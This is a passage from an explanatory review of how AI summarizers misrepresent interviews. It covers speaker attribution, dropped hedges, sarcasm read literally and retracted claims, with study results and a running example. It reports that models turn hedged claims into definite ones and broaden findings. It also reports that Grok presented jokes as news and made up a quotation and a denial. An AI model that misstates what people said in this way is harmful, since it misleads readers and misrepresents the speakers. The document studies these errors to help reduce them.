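2. The software transcribes the meeting live and compares each passage with the samples to choose a name. If fewer than 70% of the words in a passage match one voice, it tries to split the passage between speakers.
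3. After every ten utterances, GPT-4o writes a short summary of who contributed what.
4. A participant who notices a mistake can say, "Hey Cobi, it wasn't Sara who mentioned overfitting; it was Rosa."
5. A language model finds the words in question and moves them to the right person. If the passage lasts between 5 and 20 seconds, the system can keep it as another sample of that person's voice.

The researchers tested the system on recordings of 16 meetings with three or four speakers each. GPT-4o simulated the participants. It compared the summaries with the true transcript and made up to 30 corrections per meeting. The share of speaking time assigned to the wrong person fell from 22.05% to 10.43%, and the diarization error rate fell from 36.32% to 24.70%. These scores exclude overlapping speech.

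Splitting mixed passages reduced the speaker error to 17.33% before any corrections. Moving the words that participants flagged brought no further gain; with both steps, the error was 17.67%. The rest of the improvement came from using the corrected passages as new voice samples, which helped the software recognize the same people later in the meeting.

Real participants might do better or worse than the simulated ones. When the researchers checked simulated corrections on eight other meetings, 78.9% were accurate. Three of the researchers also tried a simpler prototype, which detected nine of their 13 corrections. The median correction took 18.5 seconds. A reporter who didn't want to interrupt a guest for that long could make the corrections afterwards, but the software would then have no new voice samples to use during the interview.

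Such corrections would not help with Reyes's fourth line. Its speaker label is already right, and the system cannot reassign the words to her predecessor because he was not in the room and so is not on its list of speakers.

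## Hedged statements that become flat assertions

The sentence "Reyes said the line will open by June" gets the speaker and the forecast right but makes her sound more certain than she was. Researchers have measured this error in medical notes, scientific papers and chatbot answers, but rarely if ever in interviews. Their results depend on which hedges they counted, because a hedge can limit a claim in several ways.

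### What each hedge limits

| Kind of hedge | What Reyes might say | What it limits | Flat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | "The line will probably open by June." | How likely she thinks it is | The line will open by June. |
| Source | "I heard the contractor is short of drivers." | How she knows | The contractor is short of drivers. |
| Scope | "In our trial, the tram was four minutes faster than the bus." | Which cases she means | Trams are four minutes faster than buses. |
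| Condition | "If the tests go well, we'll open in June." | When the claim holds | The line will open in June. |
| Personal opinion | "I think the old route was a mistake." | Whose judgment it is | The old route was a mistake. |

A summary can replace one kind of hedge with another. "Reyes said the contractor may be short of drivers" implies that she was estimating how likely the shortage was, when she said she had heard about it from someone else. "Reyes said the line will probably open in June" replaces her condition with an estimate of likelihood. She may be certain that the line will open in June if the test results are good, but have no idea whether they will be. Her statement would still be true if the tests failed and the opening slipped to September.

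When Reyes gives an opinion, "Reyes said" can often replace "I think" because it shows whose claim it is. It can't replace her other hedges, which show how sure she was, how she knew or which cases she meant.

"I think" is especially hard for a summarizer to handle because people use it both to express doubt and to be polite. If an interviewer says the budget was secret and Reyes replies, "I think you'll find we published it in March", she has no doubt. "Reyes said she thinks the budget came out in March" would make her firm correction sound like a vague memory. But if she says, "I think it was March, I'd have to check", she is unsure. A summarizer that kept every hedge would make some speakers sound less sure than they were.

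Research offers little help in telling the two uses apart. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* describes both "I think" and "probably" as highly dependent on context, and *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) notes that earlier work does not separate performed hesitancy from genuine hedging. An editor can ask whether the speaker would object if the hedge were cut. Reyes would object to losing "if the tests go well", but probably not to losing "I think you'll find".

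### Doctors' doubts

The most detailed evidence on lost hedges comes from medicine, where "possible pneumonia" may call for another scan and "pneumonia" for immediate treatment. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, collected 1,200 hospital discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports. Their software used a list of set phrases to find 9,184 pairs, each containing a medical finding and the phrase that showed how sure the writer was of it. The researchers did not use a language model for this step because they would then have been testing models against labels from a similar model. Two of them checked 891 pairs and judged 82% correct.

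Each phrase belongs to one of five levels. Phrases such as "no evidence of" are "certain absent", "likely" is "probable", "may represent" is "possible", and "unclear" is "indeterminate". The fifth level is for findings that the writer only wants to check for, as in "rule out pneumonia".

Three models each wrote a short summary for the next clinician to take over the patient's care and rewrote the text in plain language for the patient. The researchers looked for each finding in the output and, where it appeared, checked whether the model had kept the original level of certainty, removed the doubt entirely, moved partway towards certainty or added doubt. They ran each task with a plain instruction and again with a longer, *guarded* one that warned against changing the meaning.

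The table gives the results as percentages, with the plain instruction first and the guarded one second. The last two columns count only the findings that the model kept.

| Task and model | Findings kept | Same level of certainty | Stated as definite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 → 68 | 43 → 63 | 42 → 25 |
| Summary, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 → 62 | 46 → 63 | 38 → 24 |
| Summary, gpt-oss-120b | 53 → 59 | 44 → 56 | 38 → 29 |
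| Patient version, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33 → 37 | 34 → 43 | 45 → 40 |
| Patient version, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47 → 48 | 39 → 46 | 43 → 37 |
| Patient version, gpt-oss-120b | 48 → 51 | 38 → 48 | 43 → 34 |

With the plain instruction, the models preserved the level of certainty less than half the time and stated about two in five of the findings they kept as definite. They moved partway towards certainty in only 4% to 6% of cases and added doubt in 1% to 2%. If interviews follow the same pattern, "probably" is much more likely to vanish than to become "almost certainly", so an editor should look first for missing hedges.

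The exact rates need some caution. About 35% of the pairs are plain negations such as "no" or "denies", which are not hedges, and Du and colleagues report a single rate for all five levels. With the plain instruction, the four outcomes do not account for 8% to 16% of the surviving findings. The researchers also favoured documents with a wide range of uncertainty levels, so their sample is not typical even of clinical notes.

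The guarded instruction told the models to use only information from the source, add no interpretations and preserve the level of detail. It also included the sentence "Do not convert uncertain or hedged statements into definite statements." The full instruction raised the share of findings with the right level of certainty by 12 to 19 percentage points in summaries and by 7 to 10 points in the patient versions. Because the researchers added all these instructions at once, their results don't show how much of the gain came from the sentence about hedges. Even with the full set, the models stated about a quarter of the surviving findings in summaries as definite.

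Du and colleagues suggest that the models have less trouble recognizing a hedge than keeping it when the task calls for short, fluent text. In a further test, they showed Gemini 2.5 Flash 500 findings in short snippets of text and asked it to name the level of certainty for each. It was right 78% of the time. It did very well on plain negations and worst on "possible", which it had to distinguish from "probable". When asked to rank findings by certainty, it put two in the right order 86% of the time, but five only 48% of the time.

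A model can drop a hedge each time it rewrites a text. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), models paraphrased medical text repeatedly, and by the fifth paraphrase their tendency to raise the expressed certainty had grown by a further 13 to 20 percentage points. The same could happen to an interview that passes from notes to an article to a chatbot's summary, and a model that receives only a version without the speaker's "probably" cannot restore it.

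### Findings that outgrow the study

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) mainly study hedges that limit a claim's scope, such as "in our trial". They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, LLaMA and DeepSeek. Most were of 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and 600 were of full medical articles.

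They looked for three ways in which a summary can make a conclusion broader than the original:

- **Dropping the limits on who or what the finding covers.** One trial found that the drug dulaglutide beat a placebo at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.
- **Changing the past tense to the present.** In one study, drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of early heartbeat. A ChatGPT summary reported that coffee "does not significantly increase" them.
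- **Turning a description into advice.** One abstract mentioned "immediate implications for government communicators". Claude 2 wrote that communicators should consider using more formal designs.

The researchers counted how many originals and how many summaries contained at least one such broad conclusion. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 did. When the prompt only asked for a summary, the number rose to 46 for DeepSeek, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 89 for LLaMA 3.3. With a different prompt, LLaMA's increase over the originals grew from 69 to 73 percentage points. The Claude models' summaries stayed closest to the originals, with differences of between −1 and 20 points. Narrowing a conclusion was rare in every newer model, just as adding doubt was rare in the medical notes.

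Newer models were often worse than older ones. The increase was 31 points for LLaMA 2 and 69 for LLaMA 3.3, although ChatGPT-4.5 did better than ChatGPT-4o. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training on human ratings may reward confident answers.

For 100 full-length medical articles, the researchers also had summaries that specialists wrote for *NEJM Journal Watch*. These were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad conclusions. The model summaries came from GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, and their odds of containing a broad conclusion were almost five times as high as those of the specialists' summaries. But *Journal Watch* is written by experts for experts, and a university press office might have exaggerated more than these specialists did.

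A prompt telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled their overall odds of drawing a broad conclusion, compared with the simple request. DeepSeek's increase in broad conclusions over the originals rose from 26 to 67 points, and ChatGPT-4o's rose from 45 to 60, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 11 to 4. Peters and Chin-Yee compare the result to people thinking of a pink elephant because they were told not to, but they did not test that explanation.

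This seems to conflict with the medical study, in which the guarded instruction helped. The results may differ because the guarded instruction named the error to avoid, while a general request for accuracy doesn't specify what counts as inaccurate. "Coffee does not increase early heartbeats" might then pass as an accurate statement of the result. The two studies also used different models, texts and measures, so the comparison can't settle the matter. *From 'May' to 'Is'* reports that prompts can reduce changes in certainty but do not eliminate them.

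The studies' findings also differ on *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. At zero, the model always picks the most likely next word. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at zero than at 0.7, and they recommend zero for important work. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, always picking the most likely word distorted certainty more. Both findings could be right, because the first study measured scope and the second measured certainty. Du and colleagues ran all their models at zero and still found the errors in their table.

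### Is a broader claim always an error?

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch argues that Peters and Chin-Yee set an unusually strict standard. Abstracts in leading medical journals are among the most cautious parts of scientific writing. The same paper's discussion section often generalizes far more than the summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee counted as errors. Readers also expect a summary to explain what a result means, which usually takes some generalizing. In his view, the study shows how closely models follow an abstract's wording, but it has no principled way to tell an exaggeration from a reasonable inference.

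Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that they did not judge whether the broader claims were justified. They argue that a person who asks only for a summary should get one that keeps the original's scope, whatever the evidence might support.

The objection has some force for science, where a reader may care more about whether coffee affects the heart than about what one abstract said, but much less for an interview. If Reyes says, "In our trial, the tram was four minutes faster than the bus", it may be reasonable to infer that trams are generally faster, and a columnist could argue that in her own name. But "Reyes said trams are faster than buses" credits Reyes with the inference, and she may have mentioned the trial because she didn't want to go further. Grawitch's point still applies to harmless changes of wording, such as "Reyes said the trial tram beat the bus by four minutes", which leaves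 out nothing she would want kept.

Grawitch also tried the study's three prompts on the paper itself, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same kinds of generalization did not reliably appear. He calls this anecdotal, and one article is not enough to show that newer models have improved. There seems to be no systematic replication on newer models, so the published rates describe models available by March 2025.

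In a later study, *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested how people and models interpret *generics*, which are statements about a whole category with no "some" or "most", such as "statins reduce the risk of heart attacks". They gave 432 people (192 laypeople and 240 with advanced degrees) conclusions from real papers in three forms: as a generic, in the past tense, or with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests"). Participants rated on five-point scales how widely each conclusion applied and how credible it was. The researchers also collected 50 sets of ratings from ChatGPT-5 and 50 from DeepSeek-V3.1.

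People took the generics to apply more widely than the other two forms. Psychologists read them about a third of a point more narrowly than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers about half a point more narrowly. The models read them more broadly than laypeople did, ChatGPT-5 by a quarter of a point and DeepSeek by half a point. ChatGPT-5 also rated them a full point more credible. A scientist can therefore intend a generic as a modest claim while both the model and its readers take it as a sweeping one.

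Participants also chose the best wording for a statistically significant result of medium size. Of the human participants, 64% preferred "this study suggests" and only 6% chose the plain generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, and one answer gave the reason that hedging could "dilute the message". DeepSeek was closer to the human participants and mostly chose "suggests".

Many people found "might" too vague to be informative, so a summarizer should not add it to every claim to be safe. If Reyes said her trial "suggests" that trams are faster, "Reyes said trams might be faster" would replace a claim about evidence with a weak guess. However, Peters and colleagues studied how people and models rate single sentences and did not ask the models to summarize anything.

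### Scoring a lost hedge

Many faithfulness tests check only whether a source supports a claim, so they have no suitable category for a claim that is right except for a missing "probably". Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) use a five-level scale in *Verified Misguidance*. They put 11,200 questions from the Stack Exchange forums to ten chatbots that search the web and cite pages, then compared 761,495 cited passages with their source pages.

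The table applies their scale to a source in which Reyes says the line will probably open by June.

| Score and label | Relation to the source | Example | Share of citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, supported | Consistent with it | Reyes expects the line to open by June. | 61.2% |
| 4, amplified | More certain, broader or more specific | The line will open by June. | 7.1% |
| 3, contradicted | The opposite | The line will not open by June. | 1.1% |
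| 2, misattributed | Taken from another context | The new depot will probably open by June. | 6.1% |
| 1, fabricated | Not there at all | Students will travel free. | 24.5% |

The paper is inconsistent about how to classify lost hedges. In one description of the scale, omitting a critical qualifier counts as amplified, while presenting a hedged claim as unconditional counts as contradicted. That distinction would be hard to apply to "probably", since leaving out the word does both. But GPT-4o mini, the LLM judge that scored the citations, was instructed to count a claim as amplified if it had lost a "may" or a "suggests", and as contradicted only if the source argued the opposite. The rates come from the judge, so the 7.1% rated amplified includes lost hedges as well as claims that had become broader or gained a specific number.

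On 200 examples, the judge agreed well with the majority view of three human annotators. The 7.1% is still much lower than the rate of about two in five in the medical notes. The main reason is probably that the medical study counted only findings with a marked level of certainty, while Seo and colleagues counted every citation they could evaluate, including many from web pages that state their claims flatly and so have no hedge for a chatbot to drop. Seo and colleagues also told their judge to ignore minor differences and choose "supported" if the main claim held.

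The order of the scale suits web search better than interviews. Seo and colleagues count only the lowest two levels as failures, because a reader who opens the cited page will find no real support for the claim. By that measure, 30.6% of citations failed. But a chatbot could drop every "probably" when reporting its sources, or even reverse a claim, without raising its failure rate. In an interview summary, reporting the opposite of what Reyes said would be about as bad as inventing a statement, and removing the hedge from a promise would also be a serious error.

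### Spoken hedges

In the studies of both medical notes and scientific papers, most of the models made claims firmer or broader, and few made them weaker or narrower. Models probably do the same when they summarize interviews, especially if nobody tells them to keep the hedges. The error rates may differ, though, because a radiologist chooses from a fairly standard set of phrases and usually puts the hedge next to the finding, while a speaker can hedge anywhere.

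Suppose Reyes begins an answer with "These are all provisional" and then gives six figures in six sentences. The hedge applies to all six, but a summarizer that selects the fourth will find no hedge beside it. Du and colleagues' software would also miss the hedge, because it looked for the finding and the hedge in the same sentence. The hedge can also be in the question. If the interviewer asks, "Could it open by June?" and Reyes says, "Yes", she has agreed only that June is possible, and "Reyes confirmed that the line will open by June" would turn her answer into a promise.

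Speakers also hedge with their voices, which a plain transcript doesn't record. In "I think it's June," a speaker who stresses "think" is often expressing doubt, while one who stresses "June" may only be correcting the month.

These studies also don't cover every kind of hedge equally. The medical study mostly concerns probability, and Peters and Chin-Yee mostly studied scope. Neither measured how often models drop "I heard" or "if the tests go well", or how often they mistake a polite "I think" for doubt. A test on interviews would need to count each kind of hedge separately. It could also show each speaker the summary and ask whether it makes them sound too sure, which is harder to arrange with old hospital records.

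## Sarcasm and jokes reported as sincere views

A summary that takes sarcasm literally can credit a speaker with nearly the opposite of her view, whereas losing a hedge makes her sound too sure of something she believes. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) discusses a chat in which Alyssa brings up the singer Fergie's performance of the national anthem and says, "The best part is that she acts like she nailed it." The model's summary reports that Alyssa likes the performance.

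### How listeners recognize sarcasm

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that people in a conversation expect each other to cooperate, which includes saying only what they believe to be true. Take Reyes's sarcastic reply to a question about delays, "Oh, we're famous for our punctuality." On Grice's account, a listener reasons as follows:

1. Her answer is plainly false, and she must know that.
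2. She also knows that I can tell, so she isn't trying to deceive me.
3. She is presumably still answering my question, so she must mean something related to her words. The obvious candidate is the opposite, that the project keeps running late.

A lie breaks off at the second step, because a liar hides the falsehood.

Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025) put similar reasoning into mathematical form in *(RSA)²*. They start from an existing model of conversation, in which a listener asks what meaning would have led a speaker to choose these words. The original version gives zero probability to any meaning that the literal words rule out, so it can never detect irony. The new version adds the speaker's possible strategies, such as literal speech and irony, and averages over them:

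P(meaning | words, context) = Σ P(meaning | words, context, strategy) × P(strategy | words, context)

The delays might make a listener 80% sure that Reyes is being ironic and means "we are always late". A summarizer that takes every sentence literally in effect sets that probability to zero. In one of the paper's examples, a teacher says of a pupil who did badly in an entrance exam, "This one is really sharp." Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small language model, put the probability that he was calling her smart at 99%.

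Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson proposed a different account in 1981, in which sarcasm is a kind of reported speech without an explicit attribution. The speaker echoes a thought that she attributes to someone else, or to people in general, and shows her scorn for it. When Reyes says "famous for our punctuality", she is mocking whoever promised or expected that the project would finish on time.

The echo account covers remarks that Grice's handles badly. If Reyes says of a contractor who ignores her calls, "I do love a contractor who answers the phone," her sentence is true. On Grice's account she would mean the opposite, that she dislikes contractors who answer the phone, which is absurd. On the echo account, she scorns the idea that this contractor meets an ordinary expectation.

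A summarizer can't recover the meaning of a sarcastic sentence simply by negating it. Suppose the interviewer says that a minister expects the line to pay for itself within a year, and Reyes replies, "Sure, and then it'll pay for a new airport." Negating her reply gives "the line will not pay for a new airport," which is true but beside the point. A good paraphrase would be "Reyes ridiculed the minister's claim that the line would pay for itself within a year." The summarizer needs the interviewer's remark to write that, because the claim she is mocking appears only there.

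Some philosophers still defend a broader form of the inversion idea. According to *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021), a survey of research on style, Camp distinguished kinds of sarcasm in 2012 by whether they concern a sentence's content, the attitude it expresses or the act it performs. If Reyes says "Thanks for all your help" to a contractor who walked off the job, she reverses the act of thanking, and the sentence has no factual claim to negate. The echo account has its own weakness, because the speaker may be mocking a thought that no particular person held. In that case, a summarizer should avoid naming a target.

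### Cues in the voice and around it

Both accounts depend on what the listener already knows. Li, Nayak and Coler (2026), in *What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?*, cite evidence that a clash between the words and the situation is a primary cue, while the effect of prosody depends on the context. They also note that no single tone of voice marks sarcasm. Slower or longer speech is one of the more consistent signs across languages, but findings conflict on whether English speakers raise or lower their pitch. Laughter is another cue if the transcript keeps it. A speaker may also signal sarcasm with only a raised eyebrow, which an audio recording can't capture.

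Li and colleagues tested how much the voice alone conveys sarcasm. A synthetic voice spoke 24 sentences that could be sincere or sarcastic, each one fast or slowly, loudly or softly, and with lively or flat pitch. The 66 listeners, who had no context, rated the loud versions as more sarcastic, while speed made no significant difference. Qwen3-Omni, a model that accepts audio, rated the slow versions as more sarcastic, and loudness did not significantly affect its ratings. The listeners also agreed little with one another, so a person who hears an isolated clip may not be a reliable judge either.

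### Tests on spoken sarcasm

A model working from the recording could in principle use the prosody a transcript leaves out. In *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Omni clips from English-language sitcoms and Chinese stand-up comedy, about half of them sarcastic, and asked whether each one was. The table gives the model's *F1 scores*, which penalize both missed sarcasm and false alarms. A perfect score is 100, and guessing would get about 50.

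| What the model received | English sitcoms | Chinese stand-up |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 53.9 | 58.4 |
| Audio | 58.6 | 56.3 |
| Transcript and audio | 61.8 | 54.8 |
| Transcript, audio and video frames | 62.2 | 56.3 |

These scores come from a model with no special training for the task. Training it on labelled clips raised the scores with all three inputs to 70.1 in English and 80.3 in Chinese.

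Adding audio to the transcript helped in English but hurt in Chinese, because the model caught more sarcasm but also mistook more sincere remarks for sarcasm. On the 406 Chinese test clips, it caught 34 sarcastic remarks that it had missed from the transcript alone but wrongly flagged 43 more sincere ones. On the 181 English clips, it caught 23 more sarcastic remarks and wrongly flagged 11 more sincere ones.

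Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off with the newer Qwen3-Omni in *When Models Hear What They Expect*. As a share of all clips, adding audio to English transcripts reduced missed sarcasm by 7.5% but increased false alarms by 9.8%. About half the clips were sincere, so roughly one in five sincere clips became a new false alarm. Most people are sincere for most of an interview, so at that rate the false alarms would far outnumber the sarcastic remarks caught. A summary might then drop or reverse statements that Reyes meant sincerely.

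The researchers traced many of the false alarms to high pitch and irregular pauses. To confirm the cause, they took sincere clips that the models had classified correctly, raised the pitch by 8.8% and lengthened the pauses. The two Qwen models then labelled 34% to 61% of the English clips and 19% to 41% of the Chinese clips as sarcastic. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview mislabelled 5% to 17% of clips after the same changes. Real sarcasm in the English sitcoms tended to have a lower pitch, so the models were responding to expressive speech in general. An interviewee with a lively voice who pauses to think could trigger the same error.

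Other research suggests that models make little use of sound once they have the text. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 study of spoken question answering in which models did reasonably well from prosody alone but largely didn't use it when they also had the words. In a study of emotion recognition from the same year, models relied on the words when the voice conflicted with them. Neither study concerned sarcasm, and the false alarms show that sound affects judgments of sarcasm, sometimes for the worse.

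Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) directly compared the influence of words and delivery in *CLASH*. They made one version of each clip with the words intact but the pitch and loudness flattened, and another with the melody intact but the words hard to understand. They measured how often Qwen3-Omni gave a sarcastic clip a higher sarcasm score than a sincere one, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing.

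| Version of the clip | English sitcoms | Mandarin conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.5% | 73.4% |
| Words kept, delivery flattened | 66.9% | 68.8% |
| Melody kept, words obscured | 37.0% | 54.9% |

The model relied mainly on the words, but it still did about 11 points worse in English and 5 points worse in Mandarin when the delivery was flattened. The 37% is below chance partly because the sarcastic clips were longer, and the model gave lower scores to long, unintelligible clips. After the researchers corrected for length, the words still helped more than the melody. When the words were obscured, restoring the melody raised the sarcasm score for most clips, but the model still answered "not sarcastic" every time.

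Sun and colleagues also gave the model the preceding dialogue as text. This raised the result from 73.4% to 77.4% for the original Mandarin clips, but only from 77.5% to 78.0% for the English ones. Supplying the interviewer's questions is still worthwhile, because the speaker may be mocking a claim in one of them.

Sitcom actors and comedians want the audience to get the joke, while an official may be dry on purpose. The closest material to interviews comes from podcasts. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Sarcastic Speech Annotation in Sarcasm Detection* (2025) describes PodSarc, in which two language models and human checkers labelled 4,026 podcast utterances as sarcastic and 6,998 as not sarcastic. *ProSarc* (2026) reports F1 scores of 75.3 on sitcoms and 62.9 on PodSarc for a detector that uses only sound. Of the 50 sitcom and other clips the detector was least sure about, 24% needed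 visual cues.

All these tests also explicitly prompt a model to judge whether a remark is sarcastic. A summarizer has to detect possible sarcasm without being told to check, while deciding what to keep and how to phrase it.

### Putting the intended meaning into words

A summarizer that recognizes Reyes's sarcasm can avoid reporting her words as sincere, but it still has to work out what she meant. Peled and Reichart (2017) made an early attempt to teach this to software in *Sarcasm SIGN*, for which they collected 3,000 sarcastic tweets with five plain rewordings of each.

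Kumar, Kulkarni and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to conversation in *When did you become so smart, oh wise one?!* They called the task *Sarcasm Explanation in Dialogue* and built a dataset for it, WITS ("Why Is This Sarcastic"), from 2,240 dialogues in an Indian sitcom whose characters mix Hindi and English. For each dialogue, annotators wrote a sentence naming the sarcastic speaker, the target and what the speaker is doing, such as "Indu implies that Maya is not looking good."

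One dialogue shows why such sentences work better than negation. Monisha asks Maya to say hello to "Tommy the dog", and Maya replies, "Did you name your dog Tommy the dog?" Maya repeats Monisha's words with scorn, much as the echo account describes, and negating her question would not explain what she meant. The annotators wrote that Maya was taunting Monisha about the name.

The task was hard for the 2022 models. A text-only model correctly identified the sarcastic speaker in 77% of its explanations. Adding audio and video raised that to 91%, but accuracy in identifying the target of the sarcasm fell from 53% to 46%. Naming the wrong target would be a serious error in an interview summary, which could then report that Reyes mocked the mayor when she was mocking a contractor.

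A follow-up paper, *Explaining (Sarcastic) Utterances to Enhance Affect Understanding in Multimodal Dialogues* (Kumar, Mondal and colleagues, 2022), tested whether explanations also help software detect sarcasm. The researchers trained a model to write explanations and attached its output to sarcastic and sincere dialogues from the sitcom. A separate detector's F1 score rose from 62 to 76 when it had the explanations in both training and testing, a gain the abstract reports as "14%". When it had them only in training, the score was 68.

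With the explanations, the detector still wrongly flagged 81 of 218 sincere remarks as sarcastic, fewer than without them. The model that wrote the explanations was trained only on sarcastic dialogues, so it may have explained some sincere remarks as taunts. A prompt that asks a summarizer to explain each doubtful remark before writing should therefore also allow the answer that the remark is sincere.

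*Reading with Intent*, by Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), tests another approach, rewriting sarcastic text in a neutral tone before a second model uses it. The researchers used factual questions and the Wikipedia passages a search retrieved for them. Language models had rewritten passages sarcastically, and a model the researchers trained to change a text's tone made them neutral again. Four older models then answered the questions from the resulting passages.

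When every passage was sarcastic but accurate, the neutral rewriting raised the share of correct answers by an average of 2.8 percentage points. Individual models gained between 0.2 and 5.9 points. When some of the sarcastic passages contained false facts, the rewriting barely changed the average share of correct answers. On one such set, one model gained 4.5 points and another lost 3.1.

This method suits sarcastic text whose facts are literally true, but Reyes's sarcasm about punctuality says the reverse of the facts. Removing her tone and keeping her literal content would produce "The project is known for its punctuality", which is the error a summarizer needs to avoid. An interview tool would have to state her intended meaning, as the WITS explanations do. It should also keep the original beside the rewrite, so that nobody quotes the rewrite as Reyes's words.

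### Jokes that Grok turned into news

In 2024, the social network X used its AI model, Grok, to write headlines and summaries from popular posts. When the Los Angeles Lakers drafted Bronny James to play alongside his father, LeBron, users joked that LeBron was sleeping with a teammate's mother, his own wife. According to the sports media site Awful Announcing (2024), Grok reported that he faced accusations of an affair. The joke was literally true, so readers had to recognize it from the family relationship rather than from an obvious falsehood.

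A second basketball joke depended on slang. Columbia Journalism Review describes a Grok story that the player Klay Thompson had been accused of vandalizing houses with bricks in Sacramento. A "brick" is a badly missed shot, and after Thompson played poorly, users posted a mock statement from a victim whose house he had hit with bricks, according to Know Your Meme. So many people posted it that the event may have looked real. The Decoder reports that Grok also repeated a joke about New York's mayor sending police into the subway to shoot an earthquake.

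Inventing a quotation is a different error from misreading a joke. In July 2024, the American football coach Mike Gundy defended his decision not to suspend a player charged with driving under the influence. He said of having a few beers, "I've probably done that a thousand times in my life." He later explained that he meant everyone makes bad decisions. Awful Announcing (2024) reported that, for much of a day, a Grok headline attributed to him a quotation he never said.

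A verbatim check would have caught the Gundy quotation, because the words were not in his remarks, but it would have missed the story about Thompson, since the bricks and the vandalism were in the posts. The James story contained both kinds of error. Grok added that he had denied the allegations, although nobody had accused him and he had denied nothing. An editor who looked for the denial would have found no source for it, and might then have doubted the rest of the story.

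### How often it happens in summaries

These cases show that the error can reach the public, but not how often it happens, and they involve posts by many people rather than an interview with one person. No published study appears to have measured how often interview summaries report jokes or sarcasm as sincere views.

Ferracane and colleagues come closest to measuring how often this happens. They had linguists check summaries of everyday conversations, some of which were written for research and some taken from real speech. One of their six error categories covers jokes, sarcasm and metaphors taken literally. About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained an error of some kind, so the share with a misread joke must be lower. Everyday chat may also contain more joking than an interview on a topic like a tram budget, and GPT-4 is several generations old.

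In Ramnath and colleagues' list of error types, a misread joke would count as "changed meaning", which also covers exaggerations and questions rewritten as statements. *CADS* (2024), a review of research on summarizing dialogue, describes models that interpret text literally and miss sarcasm and irony, and found that few researchers had worked on the problem. Automatic scores may miss the problem too, because many test for entailment, meaning that the summary must be true if the source is true, and a summary that takes a joke literally passes that test.

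A study of interviews would need the recordings and, ideally, the speakers' help. Researchers could ask each speaker to mark the remarks they hadn't meant literally, then count how many of those a summary left out, reported correctly or presented as sincere. They should also count sincere remarks that a summary treated as jokes, since the tests on audio suggest that this error could be more common.

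### Four ways to handle a joke

When a remark may be a joke, a summarizer can omit it, label it as a possible joke, paraphrase the point behind it, or quote it with its context. The table applies each option to Reyes's line about the mayor.

| Option | What the summary says | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Omit | Nothing about the mayor | If she was serious, readers miss a piece of news. |
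| Label | Reyes joked that the mayor would drive the first tram. | If she was serious, the summary dismisses a real plan. |
| Paraphrase the point | Reyes poked fun at the mayor's love of publicity. | The interview doesn't show that this was her point. |
| Quote with context | Laughing, Reyes said, "And the mayor will drive the first tram himself." | It takes up space, and some readers may still take it literally. |

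In a short summary, it is best to omit the joke, since it conveys no view about the project. In a longer profile, where Reyes's manner is part of the story, quoting her with "laughing" is safer than writing that she "joked", because anyone can check the laugh on the recording, while "joked" is the writer's conclusion about what she meant.

Paraphrasing is the worst option for this line because the line has no clear point, so a model would have to invent one. It works much better for sarcasm that carries an opinion. Asked about delays, Reyes said, "Oh, we're famous for our punctuality." A summary that omitted this would lose her answer, and one that said "Reyes joked about punctuality" would leave readers guessing what she thinks. "Reyes suggested that the project often runs late" gives her view without presenting it as a formal admission. If there is room, a writer can quote the question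 and her exact reply to make the sarcasm plain.

A summarizer that has only a clean transcript should flag a possible joke as uncertain and give its time in the recording, so that an editor can listen for a laugh. If the recording doesn't settle it, the reporter can ask the speaker whether the remark was serious.

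## Retractions, corrections and changes of mind

Unlike a joke, a claim that a speaker takes back may have been her view until she withdrew it. To report Reyes fairly, a summarizer has to identify which claims she still held when the interview ended, and sometimes it also has to report that she changed her mind.

### Four ways to take something back

| What happens | Example | What Reyes stands behind | Fair summary |
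|---|---|---|---|
| She repairs a slip in the same breath | "We are 40 million over budget. Sorry, scratch that, 14 million." | 14 million | Reyes said the line is 14 million over budget. |
| She withdraws a claim later in the interview | Half an hour after forecasting June: "Forget what I said about June. I shouldn't have given a date." | No opening date | Leave out the date, or say that she withdrew a June forecast. |
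| She changes her view under questioning | She says the night buses can go. When the interviewer shows her passenger figures, she says, "Then we should keep them." | Keeping the buses | Reyes first said the night buses could go, but said they should stay after seeing passenger figures. |
| She sends a correction afterwards | By email the next day: "I've checked, and we're 16 million over." | 16 million | Reyes said the line was 14 million over budget and later corrected this to 16 million. |

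If "40 million" was a slip of the tongue, a summary that reports it attributes to Reyes a figure she never believed. She did believe at first that the night buses could go. A summary that gives only her final view of the buses is accurate, but it omits that she had changed her mind minutes earlier because of evidence the interviewer supplied.

Reyes withdraws the June forecast without replacing it. It would be wrong to summarize this as "Reyes said the line will not open by June", because she no longer makes any claim about June.

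The emailed correction isn't in the transcript, so a summarizer that receives only the transcript will report 14 million. The reporter has to supply the email and decide how to use it. Even under the Reuters rule against letting sources retract quotes, the reporter can keep the quote unchanged and add the new figure, attributed to the email.

### The parts of a spoken repair

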